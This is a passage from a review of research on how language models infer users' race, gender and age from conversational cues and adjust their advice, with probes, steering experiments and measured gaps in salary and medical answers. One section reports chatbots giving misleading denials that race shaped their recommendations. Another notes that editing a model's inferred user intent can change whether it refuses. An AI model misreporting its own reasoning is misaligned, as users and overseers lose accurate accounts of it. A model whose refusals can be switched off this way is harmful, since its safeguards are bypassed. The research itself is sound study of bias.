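Phelps also considered two groups with the same average skill, where the test is less reliable for one of them, perhaps because of a language barrier. Employers give that group's scores less weight, so its best candidates get lower estimates than equally strong candidates from the other group, and its weakest get higher ones. Fang and Moro describe an extension by Lundberg and Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills. Extra skill raises a worker's expected wage only in proportion to the weight employers give the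 score, so the group with the less reliable test invests less and ends up with lower average pay, even though both groups started with the same ability.

A stronger reply is that ignoring groups makes first guesses worse for most people. Suppose half of the service's subscribers belong to a group with a mean of 70 and half to one with a mean of 50, each with a spread of 10. If the service ignores the groups, it has to start everyone at 60. Starting people at their own group's mean is closer to the truth for 69% of them and further away for 31%, if tastes within each group are normally distributed. It also cuts the mean squared error from 200 to 100.

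This advantage shrinks quickly as people give more ratings. After one rating, the mean squared error is 80 with the groups and 133 without them. After sixteen ratings, it is 20 with them and 22 without. A service could therefore use the groups at the start and drop them later with little loss of accuracy. For the 31%, using the groups makes even the first guess worse. If the service ignored Omar's group, its first guess would be 20 points from his true average instead of 30.

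Taken strictly, the claim to be judged on one's own evidence rules out any use of other people's averages, including the average of all subscribers. The service would then have no estimate for Omar before his first rating and a very noisy one after it. The strict claim is also hard to apply consistently, because interpreting even a person's own evidence requires generalisations. A test score matters to an employer only because earlier applicants with high scores tended to do well.

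A weaker form of the claim allows group information but requires the system to look for evidence about the individual and weigh it properly. Partial pooling can meet the second requirement if it avoids the four faults. This will not satisfy someone who objects to being compared with other students at all. The objection is stronger when the result is a lower wage than when it is a bad film recommendation.

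Onuchic responds to the suspicion that the economic theory excuses discrimination by making biased inferences look efficient. She cites Tilcsik's 2021 argument that the theory can lead people to see stereotyping as useful and acceptable. She answers that an inference may be the best one available from certain information, but the decision-maker often chooses what information to collect. For instance, the film service could ask Omar at sign-up how much he likes action films. If his answer had half the noise of a rating, it would be worth four ratings and would lower his expected estimate from 70 to 55 before he had watched anything. If the service never asks, it can't defend a bad guess about him by saying it had only the group average.

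## How language models infer a user's group from cues

The film service in the last example had a record that Omar was a student. A chatbot often has no such record, but the wording of a request can hint at who wrote it. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What color is a football?" If a model takes the American spelling as a sign of an American user, it may answer "brown". If the spelling is "colour", it may describe a black and white ball. A model that made no guess about the user would mention both balls.

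Implicit personalization has two steps: the model infers the user's background from cues, and it changes its answer to suit that background.

### A causal definition

Jin, Heil and colleagues represent the process with four variables. X is the text of the request, S is its meaning, B is the background the model infers, and Y is the answer. The text can affect the answer along two paths:

X → S → Y and X → B → Y

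Implicit personalization occurs if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

The "do" means setting the inferred background to a chosen value and leaving everything else alone. Comparing the answers that British and American users get would not be enough, because the two groups may ask about different things.

In practice, the researchers could not set B inside a model, so they wrote each request in two styles with the same meaning and compared the answers. They call this indirect intervention, and they tried it on three problems.

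The first experiment used 1,650 questions with American or British wording. Answers to the two versions had an average similarity of 0.83 to 0.85 out of 1 in all seven models, which the paper counts as implicit personalization. The second used 518 essay prompts in standard American English, African-American English and the English of second-language learners. An automatic grader scored the models' essays. The paper reports a difference in quality for only one model, Alpaca, but six of the seven would meet its stated criterion for a difference. The differences also went in opposite directions in different models, so they don't show a consistent disadvantage for any group.

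In the third problem, the user first stated a true or false belief and then asked about something else. When the belief was false, accuracy fell by 7 to 9.5 points in six of the eight models tested.

The weakness of indirect intervention is that it changes the text rather than the model's inference about the user. Rewriting a prompt can slightly alter its meaning, and a model may continue British text in a British way without representing anything about the user. The researchers also acknowledge that the background they wrote into a prompt may differ from the one the model inferred.

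### Advice that changes with the user's race

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, applied the same idea to two major decisions. They asked seven chatbots to recommend five American universities or five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago, using about 120,000 artificial requests. Some requests contained no cue to the user's race, some used a few grammatical features of a dialect, some mentioned a hobby, job, club or amenity associated with a racial group, and some ended by asking the chatbot to keep the user's race in mind.

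The researchers then used government statistics to find the share of each recommended place's population that was the same race as the user. The table gives the averages for neighbourhoods recommended by six of the models. It leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the paper repeats some of that model's university figures in the neighbourhood columns.

| User | No cue | Dialect | Associated hobby, job or amenity | Race stated |
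|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45% | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| Black | 10% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| Hispanic | 30% | 32% | 40% | 47% |
| Asian | 12% | 11% | 16% | 19% |

A cue such as a hobby doubled the Black share of the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users. The effect was smaller for universities. Across all seven models, the average Black share at the recommended universities was 9% without a cue, 12% when the user mentioned a sport, club or job associated with their race, and 28% when the user stated their race.

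Some of the effect of hobbies and amenities may be legitimate. If someone wants to live near a certain kind of shop and most such shops are in Black neighbourhoods, recommending those neighbourhoods answers the request. Dialect is a cleaner test because it leaves the content of the request unchanged. Its effects were small and only occasionally significant, but the prompts changed only a few grammatical features, so prompts with more dialect features might have a larger effect.

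When users stated their race, they arguably asked the chatbot to consider it, but the answers could still be stereotyped. Llama 3.1 70B kept recommending the same few neighbourhoods to Black users, and these contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. The neighbourhoods Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half.

The explanations differed too. When dialect was the only cue, the chatbots tended to call neighbourhoods "chef-friendly" for Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" for Asian users. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers searched many words for the strongest associations. Their list for White university applicants includes "little" and "diving", which suggests that some associations are accidental.

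After each answer, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The chatbots nearly always said yes for non-White users who had stated their race, but at most 7.7% of the time when the request only hinted at race.

Some of the denials were misleading. When Gemini 1.5 Pro denied that race had mattered, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 18% Black on average, compared with 11% without any cue. The paper reports significant bias behind such denials in every model, but its size varied widely. For GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations to Black users, the two figures were 11.18% and 11.17%. A chatbot's explanation of its answer is also generated text, not a record of how it produced that answer, so researchers also look for evidence inside the model.

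### Activations and probes

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer updates the list using the earlier text, and the model uses the final version to predict the next word. The activations at the end of a request can therefore reflect a hobby that the user mentioned several messages earlier.

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something, such as the user's gender, from a language model's activations. It has a set of weights for each group. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight, adds up the results for each group and chooses the group with the highest total. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and 1. If the weights for "woman" were 1 and −1, the total would be 1. If those for "man" were −1 and 1, the total would be −1, and the probe would predict a woman. Researchers find the weights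 by training the probe on conversations in which they know the user's group. This training does not change the language model.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used probes to study how stereotypical interests affect the way a model represents the user. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. Each conversation began with an introduction that either stated the user's group or omitted it. In the next six messages, the user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical, such as miso soup for an Asian user.

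The researchers trained the probes only on introductions, so the probes could not learn the stereotypes from their own training data. The probes also had a "no information" option. To read a probe, the researchers added a sentence beginning "I think the race of this user is" and recorded the activations at that point.

Stereotypical content sometimes had a large effect on the probe's results. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe identified the user as Asian after 98.8% of the conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% of the neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

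Direct questions would not have revealed this inference, because the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when the user asked "What is my race?" or something similar. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, for example, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture" that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

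The added sentence prompts the model to guess, so a probe may detect a guess that the model would not otherwise have made. In neutral conversations, the probes also tended to classify users of Llama and Gemma as children, although nothing in the text suggested that they were.

### When the user has already said who they are

If a man tells a model he is a man and then asks about clothing design, the statement is better evidence of his gender than the question. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a stated identity usually reduced the effect of stereotypes but did not always outweigh it. The probes for Llama predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the user's stated gender conflicted with the stereotype.

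Gemma stereotyped users more widely, even though they had stated their group. For white and non-binary users, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probes predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. The stereotypes also affected Gemma's answers. When they conflicted with the user's stated gender, the share of indirect answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points.

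The researchers tried to correct the model's inference about the user's group by steering, which means changing the model's activations while it generates text. They multiplied the probe's weights for the stated group by a constant and added the result to the activations in some layers. Afterwards, the model assigned the highest probability to the stated group in more than 77% of conversations, and in all conversations for many groups.

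Steering also made the models mention the stated group more often. The study counts this as an improvement, but a user who mentions being a woman may not want every later answer to refer to it. When the steering constant was too large, the answer consisted only of the group's name.

The correction failed for users who had not stated a group. Steering towards "no information" generally made the answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often. This may be because the probe had learned to recognise an introduction without an identity rather than how a model ignores a hint.

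### Does a model have a "user model"?

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that several chatbots contain an internal "user model" of a person's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained linear probes on conversations in which ChatGPT and Llama played users from different groups. The gender probes also correctly predicted real people's self-reported gender from their Reddit comments 89.5% of the time.

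A high score doesn't prove that the language model has inferred anything, because the probe may be picking up obvious clues that remain in the activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, which is the accuracy possible from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best accuracy possible from all of it:

share of available improvement = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

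If the floor is 90%, the ceiling 100% and the probe 95%, the probe achieves half of the possible improvement over the floor. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one about users' demographics, by comparing their results with a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others. So high probe accuracy alone can't establish that a language model has a model of the user.

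Changing the activations provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues moved them along the direction that a probe had identified and compared how the chatbot answered 120 requests. The changes had the same effects as telling the chatbot about the user in words. As the researchers raised the represented socioeconomic status, the chatbot suggested more expensive items. This shows that the direction can influence answers, but not how much it does so when nobody edits it, because an artificial change may be much larger than the one a real cue produces.

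### Following a cue to a list of films

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of cues alone. For each of nine groups, they had GPT-4o write 50 pairs of conversations on the same topics. In one version, each of the five user messages contained a cue, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration. In the other, neutral details replaced the cues. Both versions ended with the same request for five films.

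The study tested five models with two measures. The first compared the meaning of the films' plot summaries, and the second was the share of films that GPT-4o classified as associated with the group. A person who labelled 90 of the films agreed with GPT-4o on 80% of them.

Cues for Black users and for children changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues for White users changed them in none. Results for the other groups were mixed. Of the 45 combinations of model and group, 31 showed a significant change on at least one measure. Without a correction for the number of tests, about four of these changes could have appeared by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain changes that appear in all five models.

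To connect these changes to the activations, the researchers compared the two conversations in each pair at the last word before the answer:

signal = length of (activations with cues − activations without cues) / length of activations for the film request alone

Here "length" means the magnitude of a list of numbers treated as a vector. The researchers took the measurement in the ten layers that mattered most for each group. To find those layers, they ran the neutral conversation, replaced one layer's activations with those from the cued version, and checked how far the model's next-word prediction moved towards its prediction for the cued version.

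Pairs with a larger signal usually had a larger change in recommendations. For cues about Black users, the correlation between the signal and the share of associated films was between 0.72 and 0.85 in the five models. The highest correlation for any group was 0.87, between the signal and the change in plot summaries for Asian cues in Llama, which means the signal accounts for about 76% of the variation between those pairs. Correlations were generally much weaker where the recommendations hardly changed.

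The signal may represent the user's race or only the topic of conversation. Mentioning Kwanzaa is a clue to the user's race, but a model might recommend related films to anyone who had just discussed it. Yan and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two explanations. Their results link the cue to the model's activations, and those activations to the films it recommends, but don't establish that a belief about the user's race is part of that link.

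They also combined cues about two characteristics, such as race and age. In the three models where they measured this, plot summaries changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each set of cues alone. If each set alone caused a change of 0.10, the two together would cause a change of about 0.13 instead of 0.20.

The measurement may explain some of this shortfall. A list of five films has limited room to show two kinds of change. Any rewording can also alter the list slightly, and adding the two separate changes counts that effect twice. Both sets of cues did affect the models' activations when combined. A weighted sum of the two separate changes matched the combined change much better than either one did alone.

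### Removing the signal

If a direction in the activations carries a cue's influence, removing it should make the answer more like the neutral one. Yan and colleagues averaged the differences between cued and neutral conversations to find a direction v for each characteristic. They then changed the activations h while the model was answering:

new h = h − α × (v · h) × v

The product v · h measures how far the activations extend along v. If it is 2, setting α = 1 reduces it to 0, which is an exact removal. Setting α = 5 changes it to −8, which moves the activations well past neutral.

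They compared this with an instruction to ignore demographics, using conversations that contained cues about two characteristics. For six of the 18 comparisons, the table shows the change in the share of films associated with the targeted characteristic. Negative numbers mean fewer such films. The removal figures use whichever strength worked best, so they somewhat overstate how well removal works.

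| Model and cues | Target | Removal (points) | Instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, race and gender | Gender | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, race and age | Race | −13.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, race and gender | Race | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Llama, race and gender | Race | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama, race and gender | Gender | +1.4 | −7.6 |
| Llama, race and age | Age | +1.8 | −7.3 |

Removal worked better than the instruction in the first four rows. In two of them, there were more associated films after the instruction. But for gender and age in Llama, the instruction reduced the associated films and removal did not.

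Removal significantly reduced the targeted films in only seven of the 18 comparisons, and exact removal did so in three. Averaging may be part of the problem, because it keeps only what the 50 conversations have in common, and much of each cue's effect was specific to one conversation.

The method could also affect a characteristic it was not aimed at. In Mistral, removing the gender direction left race-related films almost unchanged, but in Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction from conversations about race and age cut race-related films by 13.0 points and age-related ones by 10.4. The drop in age-related films could be harmful if the user is a child, because some adaptation to age is desirable. The method had little effect on general ability. Scores on a test of school and college subjects fell by at most 2.8 points, even at the highest strength.

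### Why cues for White users changed nothing

One explanation is that the models already answer as if the user were White, so a cue that the user is White changes little. The neighbourhood results partly support this. When White users stated their race, the White share of their recommendations rose by less than one point, whereas when Black users stated theirs, the Black share rose by 27 points. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that deleting every cue would remove the stereotypes but leave answers that suit White users best. A Black user who wants equally well-matched advice has to disclose more, and then risks a stereotyped answer.

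The film study alone is weaker evidence for a White default. It defined films associated with White users narrowly, as Westerns, country music biographies, stories of rural America and European historical dramas. An ordinary Hollywood film with a White cast could count as neutral, so a list dominated by such films would show no White association. The comparison of plot summaries didn't depend on these labels and also found no significant change, but 50 pairs may be too few to detect a small one.

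Hints that a user was White, such as an associated hobby, job or amenity, raised the White share of neighbourhoods from 45% to 51%. This increase would be surprising if the models already fully assumed that the user was White.

A model's default answers don't necessarily come from a belief about the user. In neutral conversations, the probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained kept predicting "no information" for OLMo, and mostly did so for Llama. A model could recommend famous universities and popular films because its training data mention them often, without representing the user as White. The user gets the same list whether or not the model has inferred their race, but removing that inference can correct the default only if the default depends on it.

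### Letting users see and change the inference

Chen and colleagues also built a prototype dashboard that displays a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during the conversation. The estimates come from probes, and the user can change any that are wrong. The system then steers the chatbot's activations to match the new value before it answers again. Someone planning a holiday could change their socioeconomic status from high to low and check whether the suggested hotels become cheaper.

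In a study with 19 people, participants liked seeing the estimates. The dashboard helped them notice biased answers, and they felt more in control. The study is too small to establish whether the dashboard makes answers fairer across many users. But it suggests that showing the estimates has a benefit that removing them in the background lacks, since people can object to an inference only if they know about it.

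The dashboard is only as reliable as its probes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for inferences about a user by having a model fill in a biographical summary of someone who had mentioned, for instance, lifting heavy weights. The inferences appeared at varying places in the text, so a dashboard that always reads the activations at the same point could miss some of them.

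*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method for reading a model's beliefs about its user and replacing them with altered ones. Changing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same request. Giving users control over every inferred attribute could therefore help some of them get around refusals.

A user who corrects the label may still get unsuitable advice. If a chatbot takes a retired engineer for a teenager, the engineer can change the age on the dashboard, but the chatbot may then give the simplified technical advice it associates with older people. To get suitable advice, the engineer would still have to tell the chatbot about their engineering experience.

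## How much inferred group membership changes answers in real conversations

In most experiments on cues, researchers write the cues themselves. The film study by Yan, Wu and Le, for example, put a cue in each of five messages, more than many people reveal in an ordinary chat. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) instead used real conversations between people and chatbots.

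The conversations came from PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 chats between paid participants and 21 language models. The participants reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. Kearney and colleagues placed each chat before each of their test questions, so a model might receive a discussion of religion followed by a request for a starting salary. The questions covered salaries, US government benefits, legal rights, medical symptoms and politically charged facts, and the right answer was not supposed to depend on who was asking. A doctor checked the symptoms, and each salary question gave the job, the location and the applicant's education and experience.

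For each question, the researchers tested whether a model's answers differed significantly between groups. Llama 3 70B answered Black and White users differently on almost half of the medical questions. For some groups and subjects, the share was over half. If there were no real differences, about 5% of questions would show a significant difference by chance.

Some differences had a consistent direction. Both Llama and the other model, Qwen3 32B, recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White ones, and were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. Older users got more conservative answers to political questions and less encouragement to see a doctor. But on legal questions, the two models tended to favour opposite groups.

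With 8,011 conversations, a test can detect even a slight gap, so a statistically significant difference can still be small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. The figure for medical questions is higher than it would be for a random set, because the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain. Most of PRISM's Black participants came from Africa, so comparing Black and White users partly means comparing people from different continents.

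### How large the gaps are

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the test and measured the gaps. They added the Community Alignment Dataset, which has 26,521 English conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States. After each conversation from either dataset, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered 50 questions on each of the five subjects. The researchers averaged each set of 50 answers into one salary or one percentage.

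Groups differed significantly in 136 of 240 comparisons, but the differences were small. Where salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the yes-or-no subjects, the average gap ranged from 0.66 percentage points for legal questions to 2.22 for benefits, and the largest single gap was 4.86. A gap of 2.22 points amounts to about one different answer in 50 questions, and a gap of 4.86 points to between two and three.

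Individual conversations made a much bigger difference than group membership did, shifting salary recommendations by up to $20,000 and the yes-or-no results by up to 50 points. But this contrast is exaggerated, because it compares the most extreme conversations with averages for whole groups. Comparing typical pairs of users is fairer, so the table shows the average difference between Gemma's salary recommendations for two PRISM users.

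| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic raised the average difference between recommendations by $173 to $194, while changing the group raised it by only $4 to $25. However, this measure is not very sensitive to gaps between groups. If the recommendations follow a normal distribution, a $342 gap between two groups' averages would raise the average difference between their members from $1,677 to only about $1,700. The table is therefore good evidence that knowing a user's group helps little in predicting the advice that user will get, but a group could still be at a small disadvantage on average.

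Even two users who shared a group and a topic differed by $1,483, so most of the variation came from something other than group or topic. PRISM has only 22 topics, so some of that variation may come from narrower subjects within them.

### Whether models could identify the user's group

Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, to read the PRISM conversations and choose the user's group in seven categories. It refused for about 7% of the conversations, mostly those on controversial topics. The table compares its score with the score from always guessing the most common group. The score is a micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage of correct answers when every user gets exactly one label.

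| Category | Kimi K2.6 | Most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi did better only for English proficiency and gender. It also chose common groups too often, and never classified anyone as 55 or older.

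A model can be less accurate than always guessing the most common group and still have picked up some clues. Suppose 73 of 100 users are White, so always guessing White is right 73 times. A model that correctly labels 14 of the 27 non-White users but mislabels 20 White users as non-White is right only 67 times, yet it is about twice as likely to label a user non-White when the user is non-White as when the user is White.

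Linear probes on Llama and Gemma found some information about users. With two groups of equal size, where guessing would score about 50, the best probes scored about 70. Stereotypical interests produced a much stronger signal in the same first author's 2025 template experiments. The researchers did not probe Qwen, whose advice differed between groups most often.

### How a topic can stand in for a group

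The researchers used regressions to test how well the user's group, the topic of conversation, and features such as emotion, politeness and readability predicted the advice. Topic was generally the best predictor. In the Community Alignment conversations, Llama recommended higher salaries after talk of luxury travel and lower ones after talk of tight budgets or job searches. The regression accounted for 78% of the variation in those recommendations.

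Topic was less dominant in PRISM. For Qwen's salary advice, some measures of word choice had larger coefficients than any topic, and topic had almost no influence on its political answers.

Some of the effects are hard to justify. Users who had discussed pets were more likely to get advice to see a doctor. After a conversation about abortion, Gemma's legal advice was more favourable to the user, while Qwen's was less favourable.

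Gaps between groups can also arise because the groups discuss different topics. Younger PRISM users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why these models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. Suppose such a conversation lowers the recommended salary by $1,000, and 12% of younger users and 4% of older ones have had one. The average recommendation would then be $80 lower for younger users, even if the model had inferred nobody's age. A 60-year-old who had discussed a job search would also get a recommendation $1,000 lower. Kearney and colleagues found that the models they tested recommended lower salaries to older users, so the direction of the age gap is not settled.

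When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to the regressions, the influence of demographic features fell by 15.1%, the average of 30 medians, one for each combination of model, subject and dataset. The medians ranged from a fall of 41.7% to a rise of 11.8%. The average fall was 21.5% for Community Alignment and 8.7% for PRISM.

The PRISM figure is the better measure of how well topics serve as a proxy for group membership. Most Community Alignment participants started from a prompt the organisers assigned at random, so their topics should reveal little about them. Topic predicts the advice better than group does, but by either figure it explains only a small part of the gaps between groups, and some of what remains may be noise.

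Telling the models to give fair advice and consider possible biases helped only with political questions, where the number of significant differences for Llama and Qwen together fell from 16 to 9. The number fell only from 15 to 14 on benefits questions and stayed at 18 on salary questions. The remaining gaps may not depend on a guess about the user's group, in which case telling a model to disregard the group would not remove them.

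### Names, dialects and stated identities give different results

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues for the same group have the same effect. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled that a user was Black or White with a first name, African American dialect, a real conversation history or a direct statement. They used the same cues for gender, except dialect.

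The kind of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. The researchers measured how each cue changed the answers compared with no cue. These changes had an average correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of cue was the same, and 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results about which race was better off. The result of a study with only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the gap in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

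Part of the explanation is that models seldom infer race from ordinary conversation. The researchers asked models to identify the race of users given cues meant to signal that they were Black. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" about 99% of the time when the prompt stated the user's race, but no model did so more than 2% of the time from a conversation history. When models did infer race, it seemed to matter. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by about $1,240 between the races it inferred, compared with $238 between the races the cues were meant to signal.

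Cues can also change answers without any sign that the model has inferred the user's group. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers. Dialect changes the wording of the request, and a prompt's reading level was related to the answers in all nine combinations.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of cue to a user's group in seven models. For each cue, it tested for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, a total of 24 comparisons. When users stated their group in a message, 20 of the 24 showed significant differences. With real conversation histories, nine did, and with a name in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation), one did. Older users got salary recommendations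 up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age.

The nine differences found with real histories may reflect particular conversations more than groups. Weeber and colleagues used only five histories per group, and their significance test treated all answers that followed the same history as independent evidence. One chat about job hunting could therefore make a whole group look disadvantaged.

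### When the cue is a voice

A person's voice can reveal their age or gender regardless of what they say. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models that accept speech. In one task, the models chose between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped response to a speaker, so an unbiased model would choose the stereotyped one about half the time.

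| Model | Elderly voices recognised | Stereotyped choices, voice only | Stereotyped choices, voice and stated age |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96% | 60% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88% | 53% | 85% |

Both models could usually recognise an elderly voice, but they stereotyped the speaker much more when the prompt also stated the speaker's age. Across all eight models, stating the speaker's group raised stereotyped choices by 20 points for elderly speakers, 9 for young ones, 5 for women and 3 for men. Replacing the recording with a transcript usually made little difference, which suggests that most of the stereotyping came from the underlying text model.

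The models also made little use of the voice when the task called for it. When asked to choose a product to suit the speaker's gender from options that differed only in a label such as "Men's" or "Women's", they were right for 66% of women and 51% of men. They were nearly always right when the gender was stated. Balanced answers to voices are therefore weak evidence that a model will treat people fairly when their age or gender is given in writing. The voices were synthetic, so real ones might have different effects.

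### Why controlled and realistic studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from designs that measure different things.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched conversations with planted cues | Whether a cue can change an answer | How often real users give such cues |
| Stated group | How answers change once the group is explicit | Whether a model would infer the group |
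| Real histories before fixed questions | Average gaps between the people who wrote them | Whether group, topic or style caused the gaps |
| Users' own accounts | How much answers vary in everyday products | What causes the variation |

A mention of Kwanzaa in a planted conversation is a much stronger cue than anything in most PRISM chats, so the larger effects of planted cues are unsurprising. The type of request may also explain some of the difference. A request for five films leaves room to guess the user's taste, while the salary questions already give the relevant qualifications. Neither Kearney and colleagues nor Neplenbroek and colleagues asked for films after ordinary conversations.

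The small gaps found after a single conversation may also not hold for a chatbot with a long memory. PRISM chats average 3.4 turns, whereas saved memories can accumulate for months. Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT users with saved memories and found that 91% had personal data stored and 54% had data in categories that European law specially protects, such as health. If a memory records someone's religion, the model doesn't have to infer it, so the experiments where the group is stated are the better comparison.

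Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested the effect of lasting information of this kind. They put political opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination into ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. The answers matched the politics that the opinions implied, mentioning "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican persona and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic one. Stored opinions can therefore affect unrelated answers, but the personas were invented and the study was too small to measure how often this happens.

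Averages can hide large effects on individuals. A gap of $342 could mean that everyone in a group gets $342 less, or that 5% of them get $6,840 less and the rest lose nothing. Averaging over 50 questions can also cancel out differences. If women get "yes" more often than men on ten questions and less often on ten others, the average may show no gap. This may be one reason Kearney and colleagues found differences on so many individual questions. They also measured the probability of each answer, while Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded only the most likely one. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 70% to 60% would appear in Kearney's study but not in Neplenbroek's.

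The participants may not have talked as they would outside a study. PRISM's organisers asked participants to discuss values or something controversial in 61% of the conversations, and about three quarters of the Community Alignment conversations began with a supplied prompt. The researchers then added an unrelated question. Someone who really wanted salary advice might already have spent ten messages discussing the job, giving the model more relevant facts but also more cues about their group membership.

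Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, tested conditions closer to everyday use by having 800 people paste 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the chatbots named Tesla in 35% of the answers from these accounts, compared with 93% when the researchers queried the models directly, without user history. Some of this difference may come from the apps' settings rather than from the information they had stored about each person.

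Wang and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, but they compared personal accounts with direct queries, not the four groups with each other. To measure group gaps in everyday use directly, a study would have to compare answers to the same questions across many people's own accounts, and record what each account had stored and what its owner had recently discussed.

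## Testing whether a model has learned the person or the group

Small gaps between groups do not show that a model has learned individuals' preferences. A high average score doesn't either, because members of a group agree about many things. Suppose Ana and Ben are in the same group and each rate the importance of four things from 1 to 10, and a program predicts the group's average ratings for both.

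| | Family | Politics | Work | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Prediction for both | 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The correlation between the four predictions and Ana's four answers is 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. For Ben it is 0.89. The average, 0.92, is high because both people rate family far above politics, as the group does. But the program predicted the same answers for both, so its predictions can't show which of them is more religious.

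A program can also match the percentage of people who give each answer without generating respondents who resemble real people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six language models answer 100 questions from each of two surveys as Americans with given demographic characteristics. One was the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family in many countries. The researchers measured the distance from real respondents to the most similar generated one, relative to the distance to the most similar other real one. A score of 1 would mean that the generated people resembled real respondents as closely as a second sample of real people would.

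On the World Values Survey, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 (lower is better). A method that drew each answer separately from the real percentages scored 1.16, even though it could combine answers that hardly anyone gives together, such as never praying and considering religion very important. Correcting the models' percentages too improved their scores to between 1.13 and 1.15, still worse than a second sample of real people.

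### The Alignment by Stereotyping study

Zhong and colleagues used the same survey to test whether models sacrifice individuality for a better average. They took 1,000 respondents from around the world and 55 questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Seven language models answered the questions in three conditions:

- With no information, the model gave its general view.
- With a profile, it knew the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.
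- With a dialogue, it read a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments instead of the profile. The respondents had never had these conversations, so GPT-5 wrote the user's messages from their profiles.

Value alignment accuracy is the correlation from the example of Ana and Ben, calculated over 55 questions and averaged over 1,000 people.

The homogenization rate is based on the group centroid, which is the group's median answer to each question. It is the percentage of people for whom

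distance(model's answers, centroid) < distance(person's answers, centroid)

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the centroid were 9, 3, 7, 5, Ana's distance from it would be 2. A prediction of 9, 2, 7, 5 for her would be at a distance of 1 from the centroid, so she would count towards the rate. Zhong and colleagues calculated the rate separately for groups defined by each of the six attributes, then averaged the results. For a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another real member of the group. This gave a rate of about 50%, as expected when comparing two people picked at random.

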